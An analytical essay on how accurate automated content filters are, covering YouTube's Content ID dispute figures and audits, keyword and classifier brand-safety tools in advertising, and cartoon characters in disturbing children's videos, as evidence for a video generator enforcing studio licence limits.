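More than half of the appeals came from uploaders who had used the shortcut. Uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes and did not appeal 94% of them. Some presumably realised that the claim was right, and others may have decided that a single video wasn't worth risking a strike, but the counts don't separate the two groups.

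### Why the reversals are not an error rate

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.66 million. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time.

The proportions of claims disputed and of disputes won by uploaders have not changed much since YouTube began publishing them. Tubefilter (2021) reported 722.6 million claims for the first half of that year, and that uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won 60% of those disputes. YouTube's *Copyright* reports that uploaders won over 70% of disputes in 2024.

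The 8.66 million reversals are about 0.35% of all claims, but the share of claims that are wrong could be higher or lower.

The 8.66 million reversals leave out every wronged uploader who didn't dispute. Someone whose holiday video has forty views has little reason to spend an evening on dispute forms just because a few advertisements on it pay a record label. If one wronged uploader in ten disputes and wins, the reversals represent about 87 million wrongful claims, or 3.5% of all claims. If only one in fifty does, they represent 433 million, or 17%. Nobody has published the real fraction, so these figures only illustrate how much the estimate depends on it.

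YouTube counts a lapsed claim as a win for the uploader. A label with thousands of small disputes may let valid claims lapse because answering them would cost more than the advertisements bring in. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a result in the uploader's favour, but it also treats the win rate as evidence that claimants don't routinely reject disputes. YouTube's figures combine lapsed claims with released ones, so outsiders can't tell how often a claimant agreed that it was wrong.

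Paul Keller, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, drew a narrower conclusion from the first report. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) argued that it proved over-blocking was real, at a time when European governments were implementing a copyright directive that pushes platforms towards automatic filters. The figures support that conclusion. Even if half of the disputes that uploaders won in the first half of 2021 involved valid claims that had lapsed, more than a million wrongful claims remain. But the figures aren't enough to calculate a rate of over-blocking, and they don't cover the copies that Content ID missed.

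### Tests with known answers

To measure errors directly, a tester has to upload material whose correct treatment is already known. Old classical music is useful for this because nobody owns the compositions. A claim on a Beethoven video can only be right if it concerns a recording that is still in copyright.

In 2018 a German music professor named Kaiser posted a video about one of his projects, with examples of the music playing in the background. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, a claim arrived within three minutes. It concerned a performance of a 17th-century piece by Biber, first published in 1962 and so in the public domain under German law. Kaiser disputed the claim and won, then opened a second YouTube account, "Labeltest", to upload more copyright-free excerpts. He soon received claims on music by Bartók,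 Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. Google mentions what appears to be the same case in its 2018 account and concedes that the recordings were out of copyright.

Content ID may well have matched these recordings correctly, if record labels had submitted the same performances as reference files. The mistake would then have been about who owned the recordings in Germany. A 1962 recording may still be protected in another country, so a claim limited to that country could have been valid. Kaiser's test was informal and used the kind of music most likely to attract wrongful claims, so it shows that such claims were easy to provoke but not how common they were.

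*Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* (Berkowitz, 2022) describes a different problem, in which filters wrongly match musicians' own performances to a label's recordings. Sony Music owns Yo-Yo Ma's recordings of Bach's cello suites but not the suites themselves, and a filter can confuse those recordings with another cellist's performance of the same notes at a similar speed. Adrian Spence, who runs the chamber ensemble Camerata Pacifica, had to appeal multiple claims on both YouTube and Facebook.

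In *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, Berkowitz (2023) ran an experiment with Beethoven's music to estimate the false-positive rates of Content ID and Rights Manager, Facebook's equivalent. The study was motivated by the harm to musicians whose work is misidentified, who lose income and spend time challenging automated decisions.

The most informative test of Content ID is *Out of Tune*, an audit by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert. They uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube and assessed how accurately Content ID treated different kinds of copyrighted work. Their 2025 abstract reports an over-enforcement rate of 45% (videos that drew a claim when they should not have) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (videos that drew no claim when they should have).

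Each rate appears to be a share of its own group, which would mean that 45% of the videos that deserved no claim got one. Tossing a coin for each video would make both rates 50%, which is barely worse. The team still judged the technology to be advanced and attributed the errors to the arrangements around it. Copyright trolls, who claim works they don't own, drove the wrongful claims. Major labels were better protected than independent ones because they made better use of the program. The team traced these imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access. It also found that Content ID does not account for differences in copyright protection between regions, which fits Kaiser's experience.

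This 45% isn't comparable to the 0.35% from the dispute figures. The audit counts wrongful claims as a share of uploads that deserved none, and the researchers knew the right answer for each upload whether or not anyone complained. The dispute figures count successful complaints as a share of all claims. The audit also doesn't describe ordinary uploads. Most people's videos match nothing, so the researchers must have used material that somebody was likely to claim. That makes sense for an audit, but it means the 45% rate can't be applied to YouTube as a whole.

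### Correct matches, wrong claims

The audit's main lesson is that a program can match an upload correctly and still enforce a wrong claim. A match only shows that the upload contains material from a reference file. Whether the claim is right also depends on whether the claimant owns that material, whether the uploader has a licence, and whether the law allows the use without one. The program can't determine any of these from the sound or the picture.

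YouTube itself gives examples of Content ID producing wrongful claims. A news channel uploaded NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up with claims against other news channels and creators who had used the same footage, and even against NASA's channel. Each match was presumably accurate, but the footage was in the public domain. YouTube also describes a talk show that submits a whole episode as a reference file, including a clip from a film that a guest is promoting. This may lead to a claim against the film-maker's official upload of the film.

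Something similar seems to have happened in 2019 to players of the game *Beat Saber*. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) reports that hundreds of their videos drew claims because of *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, although neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster had meant to target them. Techdirt blames the automated system, but the faulty reference file contributed at least as much to the problem. One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, compared with one or a handful for a mistaken removal request sent by a person.

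Some wrongful claims are deliberate. In 2018, a third party claimed a song by the musician TheFatRat, and the musician's dispute failed, according to Techdirt's *YouTube's $100 Million Upload Filter Failures Demonstrate What A Disaster Article 13* (2018). YouTube's figures on abuse cover tools other than Content ID. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers judged that 6.17% of removal requests made through the public web form were probably based on false claims of ownership, compared with 0.96% of those made through the Copyright Match Tool, which fewer people can use.

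YouTube treats false ownership claims as a reason to keep Content ID restricted, whereas Bechtold and colleagues blame the access rules for much of the uneven enforcement. Both could be right. Opening the program to everybody would probably bring in more false owners, but restricting it leaves many small labels without reference files, so copies of their music go unclaimed. Some false owners have evidently got in despite the restrictions.

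In one well-known Content ID failure, the claimants did own the music they claimed. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts judge whether one song copies another. The speakers included the experts from opposite sides of the "Blurred Lines" lawsuit, who played parts of the songs to make their points. Content ID matched the songs, and one of the music companies blocked the video, according to the Engelberg Center (2020), the school's centre for innovation law and policy. The school's specialists were certain that the video was lawful but couldn't find out whether they might lose the whole channel if they lost a dispute. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

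The program had correctly found the songs but could not tell that they were part of a lecture. Length conditions set by the owner would not have helped much, because a lecturer has to play enough of a song for the audience to hear the similarity.

### Films that stayed up

Content ID also misses copies, some of them widely watched. Adalytics, which studies online advertising, looked for copied material on YouTube in 2025, partly because of its clients' interest, and asks on its own page whether YouTube was billing advertisers for slots on infringing videos. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that the unauthorised uploads had drawn more than 250 million views in total. Many were films from major studios, uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025. Disney released its remake of *Lilo & Stitch* in cinemas on May 23, 2025, and more than 200,000 people had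 watched it on YouTube by the time Adalytics reported.

A YouTube spokesperson replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. That figure alone isn't enough to calculate Content ID's recall, which also depends on how many videos it missed, and Adalytics had not counted all of those.

A film may stay on YouTube because its owner chose to run advertisements on it after Content ID found it. Disney is unlikely to have done that with a film in its first days in cinemas. Disney may not yet have sent a reference file, leaving the program with nothing to compare the copies with, or the uploaders may have disguised the copies. YouTube acknowledges that some channels alter videos to get past the program, and that it can also miss very brief uses.

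A complete film should be easy to catch because it is long and distinctive, and its owner has strong reason to want it removed. A studio with a character licence would have to find a few seconds of a newly drawn character doing something the licence forbids, which is much harder.

### YouTube's defence and its critics

YouTube reports that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims and win most of those disputes. It describes disputes as a routine part of a healthy system and says the process gives recourse to people who believe they have the right to use claimed material. A YouTube team uses software and human reviewers to look for faulty reference files. If an owner doesn't respond to a query about a suspect file, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. YouTube also closes tens of thousands of accounts each year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

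YouTube can also argue that most claims do little visible damage. Owners chose to monetise more than 90% of the 2025 claims, so those videos normally stayed up. By December 2024, owners had earned more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the program. If the owner and the uploader both want the revenue during a dispute, the ads keep running and YouTube pays the revenue to whoever wins the dispute.

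The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues in its white paper on Content ID that the low challenge rate reflects creators' fear of disputing claims. EFF says a dispute can end in a copyright strike, and creators who get three strikes within 90 days lose their channel and all their videos, while the rightsholder loses nothing by rejecting a dispute. EFF also notes that a few seconds of material can trigger a match, that a creator who has paid for a song still gets a claim, and that several companies can claim the same video. One ten-hour recording of white noise drew a claim on less than a second of it and five other bad matches.

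EFF campaigns against mandatory filters and built its paper around three prominent video-makers with complaints, so the paper is better evidence of how people respond when things go wrong than of how often they do, for which it is poor evidence. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) found something similar in *We learn through mistakes* without starting from aggrieved creators. They interviewed social media creators about copyright moderation and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting. Fear of punishment and inability to use the appeal processes directly influenced what the creators made. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied creators who publish videos complaining about claims, which is one of the main ways creators can push back against a platform.

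If uploaders often leave out songs to avoid claims, YouTube's counts understate over-blocking, and no change to the dispute process would fix that. A music critic who leaves out a song, or cuts it when the upload check raises a warning, loses a use that the law would probably have allowed, but there is no dispute to count. YouTube is still right that most undisputed claims may be valid, since many uploads do contain other people's songs. It could settle much of the argument by letting independent reviewers check a random sample of undisputed claims, say 5,000, and publishing how many were wrong.

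### What a video generator could use

Fingerprints can't identify a licensed character such as Elsa in a newly generated clip, because the clip doesn't copy an existing file. Content ID's closest equivalent to a character detector is melody matching, which recognises a tune across different performances. A tune has to keep most of its notes to remain the same tune, but Elsa remains the same character when she is seen from behind, wears a different dress or appears as a clay figure.

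YouTube says that Content ID's matching must not extend to works that are merely similar, and it bars sound-alike recordings from serving as reference files. Those rules reduce false matches. An identity check for a licensed character can't reduce errors in the same way, because it can only look for similar pictures. Content ID's matching technology is therefore probably the part of its record least useful to a developer trying to predict how such a check will perform.

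A developer could still use fingerprints to compare users' reference clips with a studio's films before generating anything, and to check soundtracks for known recordings. Once a reviewer has found a forbidden clip, its fingerprint can also stop other people from posting the same file, but it would not stop anyone from generating a new clip with the same prompt. In the second half of 2023, YouTube used this kind of matching to prevent more than 4 million uploads that copied videos it had already removed.

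The way Content ID stores owners' instructions transfers better. It keeps thousands of owners' rules, applies them by country and sends doubtful cases to a person. YouTube (2021) describes a queue of pending claims for these cases. A developer with licences from several studios would need much the same arrangement. But Content ID's conditions concern only the type and amount of matching material. Disney can set it to block any upload with more than a minute of *Cinderella*, but not to block *Cinderella* only when the clip appears in a drinking game, because Content ID doesn't check context. Its long record therefore covers only identity checks, in easier conditions than a generator would face. It offers no evidence about enforcing limits on context, which Disney and OpenAI had to write a whole appendix for.

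The option to monetise also makes Content ID's mistakes less harmful than a generator's would be. When Content ID wrongly monetises a video, the uploader loses some money, but the audience can still watch. The legal scholar Grosse Ruse-Kahn examines the incentives behind the shift from blocking users' videos to earning from them. Those incentives depend on owners earning enough. Tubefilter's *The current reality of rights management and Content ID on YouTube* (2026) argues that owners earn less from unauthorised use in Shorts than they did from longer videos, and that many are turning to strikes and takedowns as a result.

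Enforcing a licence limit requires blocking from the start. If Disney doesn't want Mickey Mouse to drink whisky, a share of the advertising revenue won't make the clip acceptable, so the filter has to block it. The filter will also block harmless clips that it misclassifies as forbidden, and the users who requested them will get no video.

A developer would learn even less about its generator's mistakes from disputes than YouTube learns about its own. An uploader who has spent a week editing a video has a reason to dispute a claim on it, but a user whose clip is blocked will usually just type another prompt. The hypothetical service described earlier blocks 1,940 clips a day, 990 of them wrongly. If its users disputed blocks as often as YouTube's uploaders dispute claims, the developer would receive about ten disputes a day. To find the other wrongful blocks, it would have to review a sample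 of its refusals.

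## Brand-safety filters in online advertising

Content ID searches an upload for a known recording and ignores whatever surrounds it. Advertisers can already recognise their own advertisements, but they want to know what is on the page or in the video beside them. For more than a decade, companies have sold filters that judge this, mostly under the name of brand safety. Because these filters check only context and not identity, their record is the best available evidence of how hard the context check is.

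In its strict sense, brand safety covers material that no mainstream advertiser wants to pay for, such as terrorist propaganda. Each advertiser makes its own choices about other material, which the trade calls brand suitability. Rijo's *Explaining brand suitability* (2026) points out that a page that suits a company selling violent video games may be unacceptable to one selling toys. Most of Disney's brand appendix probably falls under suitability, since it covers things, such as drinking whisky, that are generally acceptable but unsuitable for a character like Mickey Mouse.

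### How the filters work

Software auctions much of the web's advertising space as pages load, and the buyer never sees the page. The oldest safeguard is the keyword blocklist, for which an advertiser or its agency lists unwelcome words. The filter excludes any page whose address or text contains one of them. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) reports that, according to publishers, some lists have grown to 3,000 words.

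Later filters use classifiers. Verification companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) crawl pages in advance, and their language models assign each page to categories such as violence or alcohol, usually with a risk level. Some newer tools also analyse video frames and sound.

*Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) describes two points at which an advertiser can use these ratings. Before the purchase, the advertiser's bidding software looks up the page's stored rating and declines to bid if it falls outside the advertiser's settings. The software can't wait for a fresh rating because the auction closes in milliseconds. Pages that no crawler has visited have no rating, and Google's buying tool lets advertisers refuse them. After the purchase, code attached to the advertisement runs wherever the advertisement is placed, and either reports the surroundings or blocks the advertisement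 before it displays.

A video generator can't store ratings in advance, because a clip doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. Advertisers are starting to face the same problem in chatbots. In October 2026, IAS was measuring brand safety in ChatGPT for a hand-picked group of advertisers, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (2026).

### A common list of categories and risk levels

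The nearest public model for a brand appendix comes from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded in 2019. American agencies had written a similar document the year before. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* first appeared in September 2020 with eleven categories of sensitive content, and GARM later added misinformation as a twelfth. For each category GARM defined a floor, below which nobody should advertise, and three levels of risk above it. Two of the categories cover much of what a studio would worry about:

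| Level | Death, injury or military conflict | Drugs, tobacco and alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Incitement to violence, graphic wilful harm, live footage of military action | Promoting illegal drugs, or promoting tobacco and alcohol to minors |
| High risk | Depictions of death or injury, insensitive treatment of war | Glamorised or gratuitous drug use, irresponsible content that encourages minors to smoke or drink |
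| Medium risk | Drama, breaking news and opinion | Drama, breaking news and opinion |
| Low risk | Educational and scientific treatment, news features | Educational and scientific treatment, news features |

An advertiser chooses a cut-off for each category. Rijo gives the example of an airline that accepts content about online piracy and feature articles about aviation safety, but rejects live footage of a crash. In 2021, DoubleVerify turned a similar scheme into a product with 89 settings.

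The framework is a few pages long, and a studio's lawyers could adapt it in an afternoon, but applying it is harder. A death scene in a film is both a depiction of death, which is high risk, and a dramatic depiction of death for entertainment, which is medium risk. A clip of Darth Vader strangling an officer on the Death Star and a clip of him shooting shoppers in a supermarket are both drama, so a reviewer would have little basis in the framework for allowing the first and blocking the second. Reviewers must also decide for themselves what counts as "insensitive" or "gratuitous". The high-risk entry for spam mistakenly describes online piracy, and nobody seems to have corrected it.

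Elon Musk's company X sued WFA and several large advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott, and WFA closed GARM. A notice on the page for WFA's *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022) dates the closure to August 8, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it.

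The alliance has ended, but its categories are still in use. The publisher DPG Media lets advertisers choose from twelve categories at low or medium risk, according to its *Brand Suitability Controls*. It leaves out the high-risk level because it considers that level irrelevant to its own content.

### Regulators and exclusion lists

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the six biggest advertising agencies had colluded to impose common brand-safety standards, and that this shielded them from competition and cut off revenue to disfavoured political viewpoints. It placed conditions on the merger of Omnicom and IPG in September 2025, then acted against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in April 2026, and later against Havas. The Havas order bars the agency from agreements that set common standards or restrict advertising on politically motivated criteria.

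The FTC objected in particular to the floor, alleging in its complaint that sites containing "so-called 'misinformation'" fell below it and risked losing all advertising, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026). WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

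The FTC's 2025 consent order bars Omnicom from using broad lists to include or exclude publishers, or hiring outside vendors to create them, Marketing Dive reports. Omnicom may still act on political viewpoints when an individual advertiser has agreed to this or discussed it with the company, according to Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, thinks the order's main purpose is to intimidate agencies and that advertisers may lose the most.

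These orders bind the agencies and cover ad buying, so they don't affect a studio that gives a developer its own list of forbidden scenes. If competing studios wanted to agree on a common list, their lawyers would probably study the FTC's complaint first, so developers may wait some time for a single industry standard.

### Articles that lost their advertising

Keyword lists have produced the most over-blocking. CHEQ found that the most widely read article about the Disney+ streaming service in 2019, an alphabetical list of its titles, was blocked because it mentioned *Attack of the Clones*. Lists also blocked a story on the first image of a black hole for the word "violent", and a story about wildlife at Chernobyl for the word "disaster". Some advertisers were still blocking "Manchester" two years after the bombing there. Only nine of the 100 most-read *New York Times* articles of 2019 would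 have passed a typical list, although CHEQ accepted that some of the others, such as reports of shootings, should be blocked.

CHEQ also put a price on this. It estimated that keyword lists cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019 by blocking safe content. CHEQ paid for the study, which it carried out with the University of Baltimore's business school, and it sells its own brand-safety technology, so a large loss from keyword lists suited its marketing. It describes the calculation in four steps:

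1. Advertisers spent $12 billion on American online news.
2. Keyword lists applied to 80% of advertisements on premium news sites.
3. About 40% of the content on such sites was safe.
4. Keywords wrongly blocked 57% of that safe content.

Multiplying these gives $2.2 billion, well short of the published figure. CHEQ may have left out the 80%. Without it, the loss comes to about $2.7 billion for the United States and $98 million for Japan, which is exactly CHEQ's Japanese figure. The method also seems to treat a blocked page as earning nothing, although another advertiser with a shorter blocklist might buy the space for less. A Reuters executive was still citing the published figure six years later, in an article that credited it to the wrong company.

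A newer test has a better design, though the companies behind it also had an interest in the result. IAS and Reuters took pages that IAS's own context classifier had cleared and checked how many would trigger a typical keyword list. In the news section 54% would have, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*. In the lifestyle section only 4.27% would have, but those pages accounted for 13.5% of the section's ad impressions. One was about a film shoot for *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, and its URL contained the word "shot".

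IAS and Reuters ran no real campaigns, so the 54% describes what a list would do if an advertiser used it. IAS says that keywords alone block just 0.25% of the impressions it handles, while Reuters' general manager for digital says that most advertisers use extensive lists. Both could be true because the IAS figure covers every kind of site and leaves out impressions that another filter would also have blocked. IAS also wants advertisers to replace keyword lists with its context classifier, which the test used as its standard of correctness. If the classifier wrongly cleared some pages, the test would have counted the keyword list as wrong for correctly blocking them.

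The filters most affect coverage of subjects that are always in the news. Sightline Media, a large publisher of military news, told CHEQ that it continually had to ask advertisers for exceptions. Jo Allan recalls in Press Gazette that during the pandemic, advertisers added "coronavirus" and "Covid-19" to their lists, which excluded government announcements, practical advice and even weather forecasts. Newsworks, the marketing body for British news publishers, predicted that this would cost publishers up to £50 million. Newsworks is an interested party, and nobody seems to have checked its forecast against actual revenue.

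Publishers that serve minorities lose advertising for using ordinary words about their readers. CHEQ reported that keyword blocklists blocked 73% of neutral or positive stories on LGBT sites because of words such as "lesbian" and "same sex". Executives at about half a dozen Black-owned publishers said that filters sometimes blocked 15% to 37% of their traffic, according to Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*. These are the publishers' own estimates from a few interviews, so they are weak evidence of the average. But a keyword filter cannot tell an insult from a self-description, and a prompt filter that refused any request containing "gay" to keep a cartoon character out of sexual scenes would have the same problem.

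### Three classifiers, three opinions

Classifiers that read a whole article probably avoid many mistakes like the *Attack of the Clones* one, but they still disagree with each other a great deal. In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues compared ratings from DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle. Advertisers' software normally keeps these ratings private, but some publishers load them into their own pages, where the team could read them. The team visited 4,352 articles on 51 news sites and recovered ratings for 3,219.

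| Company | Categories | Articles rated | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 22% |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | about 35% |
| IAS | 29 | 1,666 | 54% |

Of the articles, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one company, and the share was higher on general news sites (52%) than on specialist ones (33%). These ratings don't show how many articles lost their advertising, because each advertiser decides which categories to avoid. The team counted an article as unsafe under IAS if IAS flagged it in any category, which partly explains IAS's high figure.

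When two companies had rated the same article, they disagreed about its overall safety 23% of the time. The companies disagreed on 42% of the 89 articles that all three had rated, but all of those articles came from Forbes. Some agreement happens by chance when most articles are safe, so the team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum. Alpha for the three pairs of companies was 0.53, 0.42 and 0.19.

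Some of this could be because the companies use different lists of categories, so the team also compared categories that two or more companies shared. At least one company flagged the article in 369 comparisons, and the companies did not all agree in 231 of these (63%). Oracle and IAS disagreed on hate speech 27 times out of 31. Disagreement was less frequent for death and injury, where Oracle and DoubleVerify disagreed 24 times out of 42.

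The team had no correct labels to check the ratings against, but if two companies mean the same thing by "hate speech", one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Some errors are obvious. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs, and Oracle filed a *New Yorker* article about Black identity under crime. IAS also rated one article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" but safe for "Drugs".

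Three well-funded companies classified professionally edited English using category names that look almost interchangeable, yet their results differed. This is probably the most useful finding in the field for a studio, even though it concerns text and a studio would be checking video. Video adds movement, sound and tone, which create more ways for classifiers' results to differ.

### Advertisements beside extreme material

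The filters also let through clearly unacceptable content. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that well-known brands' advertisements were running on YouTube beside extremist videos. By the newspaper's count, more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending. Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa apologised on March 20, and the next day the company announced stricter content policies and more controls for advertisers. Smith and colleagues point out that YouTube already had keyword-based controls at the time.

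Seven years later, a multinational company asked Adalytics, an advertising research firm, to review its ad placements. The company was paying for keyword blocking and for checks both before and after purchase, and its agency, bidding software provider and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reports that advertisements for Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Disney and dozens of others ran on Fandom, a host of fan-written encyclopedias, on pages whose titles consisted of obscenities or racial slurs. One page repeated a slur 5,861 times.

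It is puzzling that a keyword list could miss a slur in a page's title when others were flagging "disaster" in a story about wildlife. One possible explanation is how vendors rate pages they haven't read. *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) refers to vendors that give an unclassified page the rating of its whole site. Fandom is mostly harmless, so a vile page there could pass because of the site's thousands of pages about video games. Some advertisers may also have set up their filters badly.

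Adalytics searched for objectionable pages and says it makes no claim about how common such placements are or what caused them. The vendor code it found in the advertisements may have been there to detect fraud rather than judge content. The report does show that the failures occurred and that major brands' money was involved.

A second Adalytics report, *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* (2025), describes an advertisement that the firm came across while studying advertisements served to bots. The advertisement was on an image-hosting site, beside what appeared to be an explicit picture of a child. Several large advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of measured impressions on the site as safe or suitable. Uploaders could hide their pages from search engines, so that only someone with the exact address would find them. A crawler that reads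 pages in advance is unlikely to be able to rate these pages, so a "safe" rating for one of them is a guess about the site.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that advertisements for McDonald's, Microsoft and Disney appeared on YouTube beside music videos by white supremacist bands. YouTube had generated the videos itself through an automatic process that creates pages for musicians.

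### The vendors' defence

DoubleVerify replied to the first report the day it appeared. In *Upholding Accuracy* (2024), it demanded a correction and argued that outside researchers lacked the information to judge its classifications. IAS also attacked the methodology, according to Digiday's *What transparency could look like for AI-powered brand safety tech*. DoubleVerify added that no customer had complained about the accuracy of its categories. Executives at DoubleVerify and Fandom told AdExchanger that the vast majority of advertisers on Fandom had not had this problem, which is plausible because few people visit such pages.

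The lack of complaints offers limited reassurance, because customers who can't see where their advertisements ran are unlikely to complain. One marketer told Adalytics that none of the advertising platforms or verification vendors their company used provided page-by-page reports as standard.

After the second report, DoubleVerify called the material abhorrent and said that Adalytics had not shared its data before publication and regularly misrepresented how DoubleVerify's tags work. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring* reports that the company then widened its monitoring. DoubleVerify is suing Adalytics for defamation over a separate report about bots, and MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that a judge allowed the case to proceed in April 2026. The suit does not affect the brand-safety findings, but it may make other outside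 testers more cautious.

The industry's accuracy figures look impressive, but most of them don't measure what a studio would want to know:

- Google has stated that YouTube is 99% brand safe by GARM's floor. This describes how much of the content is acceptable, and it would be true of an unfiltered service where only 1% of the content fell below the floor. It gives neither the recall of YouTube's filters nor their false-positive rate.
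- IAS has advertised that it is 42% more accurate than the next best provider. A reader can't interpret this without the other provider's accuracy.
- DoubleVerify reports violations in 4.8% of the placements in protected campaigns and 13.8% in unprotected ones, according to PPC Land. This is more informative, since it compares results with and without a filter. But DoubleVerify both runs the filter and counts the violations. If its classifier misreads a page, it may let the advertisement through and then record the placement as suitable.

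A studio that relied on a developer's own classifier to report breaches of its licence limits would have the same problem as DoubleVerify's customers. The studio would need people, or at least a different model, to judge a sample of the clips.

Independent audits are patchy. The Media Rating Council, the American body that accredits audience and advertising measurement, has had a standard since 2018 for judging pages by their images, video and sound as well as their words. Few companies have applied for accreditation, according to Ivie and colleagues, who work for the council. In October 2025 the council gave vendors six months to stop selling text-based and keyword-based checks under the name "Brand Safety". Zefr has since become the first outside vendor to win accreditation for rating individual YouTube videos, TechIntelPro reports. Meta withdrew from the brand-safety audits a few months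 after Facebook's and Instagram's feeds passed, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*.

### Does the placement harm the brand?

Brand-safety filtering is based on the belief that appearing beside objectionable content hurts a brand, but experimental results are mixed. Smith and colleagues summarise three experiments. Bellman and colleagues found in 2018 that advertisements were no less effective when they ran before "unsafe" YouTube videos. Lee, Kim and Lim in 2021, and Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami in 2023, found that placement beside offensive or unsafe content made advertisements less effective and damaged the brand's reputation.

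None of this is a strong case for blocking the news. A war report in a newspaper is not offensive in the way an extremist video is, and Digiday reports that publishers cite research showing that advertising beside hard news does no harm. Much of that research presumably comes from people who sell advertising space. Still, in the 2023 study of more than 200 decision-makers at companies with large advertising budgets, over 80% were concerned about brand safety, and they said they would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee.

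A licensor has more reason to worry than an advertiser. Few readers would blame a brand for an article next to its ad, but a generated clip can show the character itself holding whisky. The experiments tested only neighbouring content, so they don't measure that harm. Even if they showed that advertisers worry too much, Disney's concern could still be justified.

### Who finds out about the mistakes

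An advertiser has almost no way to notice over-blocking. When its software does not bid on a safe article, the budget goes to another page and the campaign still reaches its target number of impressions. The publisher loses revenue, often without knowing why. Sightline's vice president of revenue operations called the search for the cause "a guessing game". Publishers have no routine equivalent of a Content ID dispute, in which the injured party at least knows that a claim exists.

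One publisher quoted by Digiday blames the vendors, whose business depends on blocking. Vendors have begun to sell remedies. IAS offers a service that shows publishers how buyers are blocking their pages. DoubleVerify reports that Vodafone Germany cut its block rate by 72% after switching to a newer product, while the spending that DoubleVerify classes as waste fell by 79%. These figures come from DoubleVerify's promotional case study of one customer, but because blocking fell that far without more bad placements, the older product was probably blocking many safe pages.

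A developer enforcing licence limits would be in a better position to find its mistakes, because it has the prompt, the clip and the rule that triggered the refusal. Before reviewing refusals, though, it would have to check whether people can apply the studio's list consistently. Two of the studio's employees could separately judge the same 500 clips. Where they disagree about what counts as glamorising alcohol, the developer has no correct answer to train a classifier on.

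## Familiar characters in forbidden scenes: children's videos, Fortnite and Meta AI

Several well-known characters and voices have appeared in violent, sexual or obscene content. This happened on a large scale with cartoon characters in YouTube videos from about 2016, with an AI-voiced Darth Vader in the online game Fortnite in 2025, and with film actors' voices in Meta's chatbots the same year. The YouTube uploaders had no permission. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, and Meta had licences for the voices they used and had reportedly given assurances about them.

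### Peppa Pig at the dentist

The journalist Laura June noticed something wrong with a Peppa Pig video her three-year-old daughter was watching. A dentist with a huge syringe pulled out Peppa's teeth while she cried. The animation was crude but close enough to convince the child. BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) reports that its own reporters then found hundreds of similar videos, with characters from *Frozen*, the Minions films and *Thomas the Tank Engine*. One channel that mixed such characters with animated violence and toilet humour had more than five billion views. Disney and the distributor of Peppa Pig declined to comment. YouTube removed several channels the reporters had flagged, including the one that carried the dentist video.

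The failure was in YouTube's context check, to the extent that it had one, and not in the identity check. Uploaders put the characters' names in the titles because they wanted children and YouTube's recommendation software to recognise them. The main site relied heavily on viewers to flag videos for staff to review, while, according to Engadget (2017), algorithms did most of the filtering for YouTube Kids, the separate app for children. Content ID was little use against newly drawn cartoons.

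In June 2017 YouTube announced that it would remove advertising from any video that showed family entertainment characters behaving in a violent, offensive or otherwise inappropriate way, even as comedy or satire. The rule looks much like a licence limit because it depends on both the character and the scene, but YouTube wrote it for all such characters at once and their owners had no say in it. Since the rule covered satire, YouTube did not have to decide which videos were parodies. Parodists lost their advertising income, but their videos stayed up.

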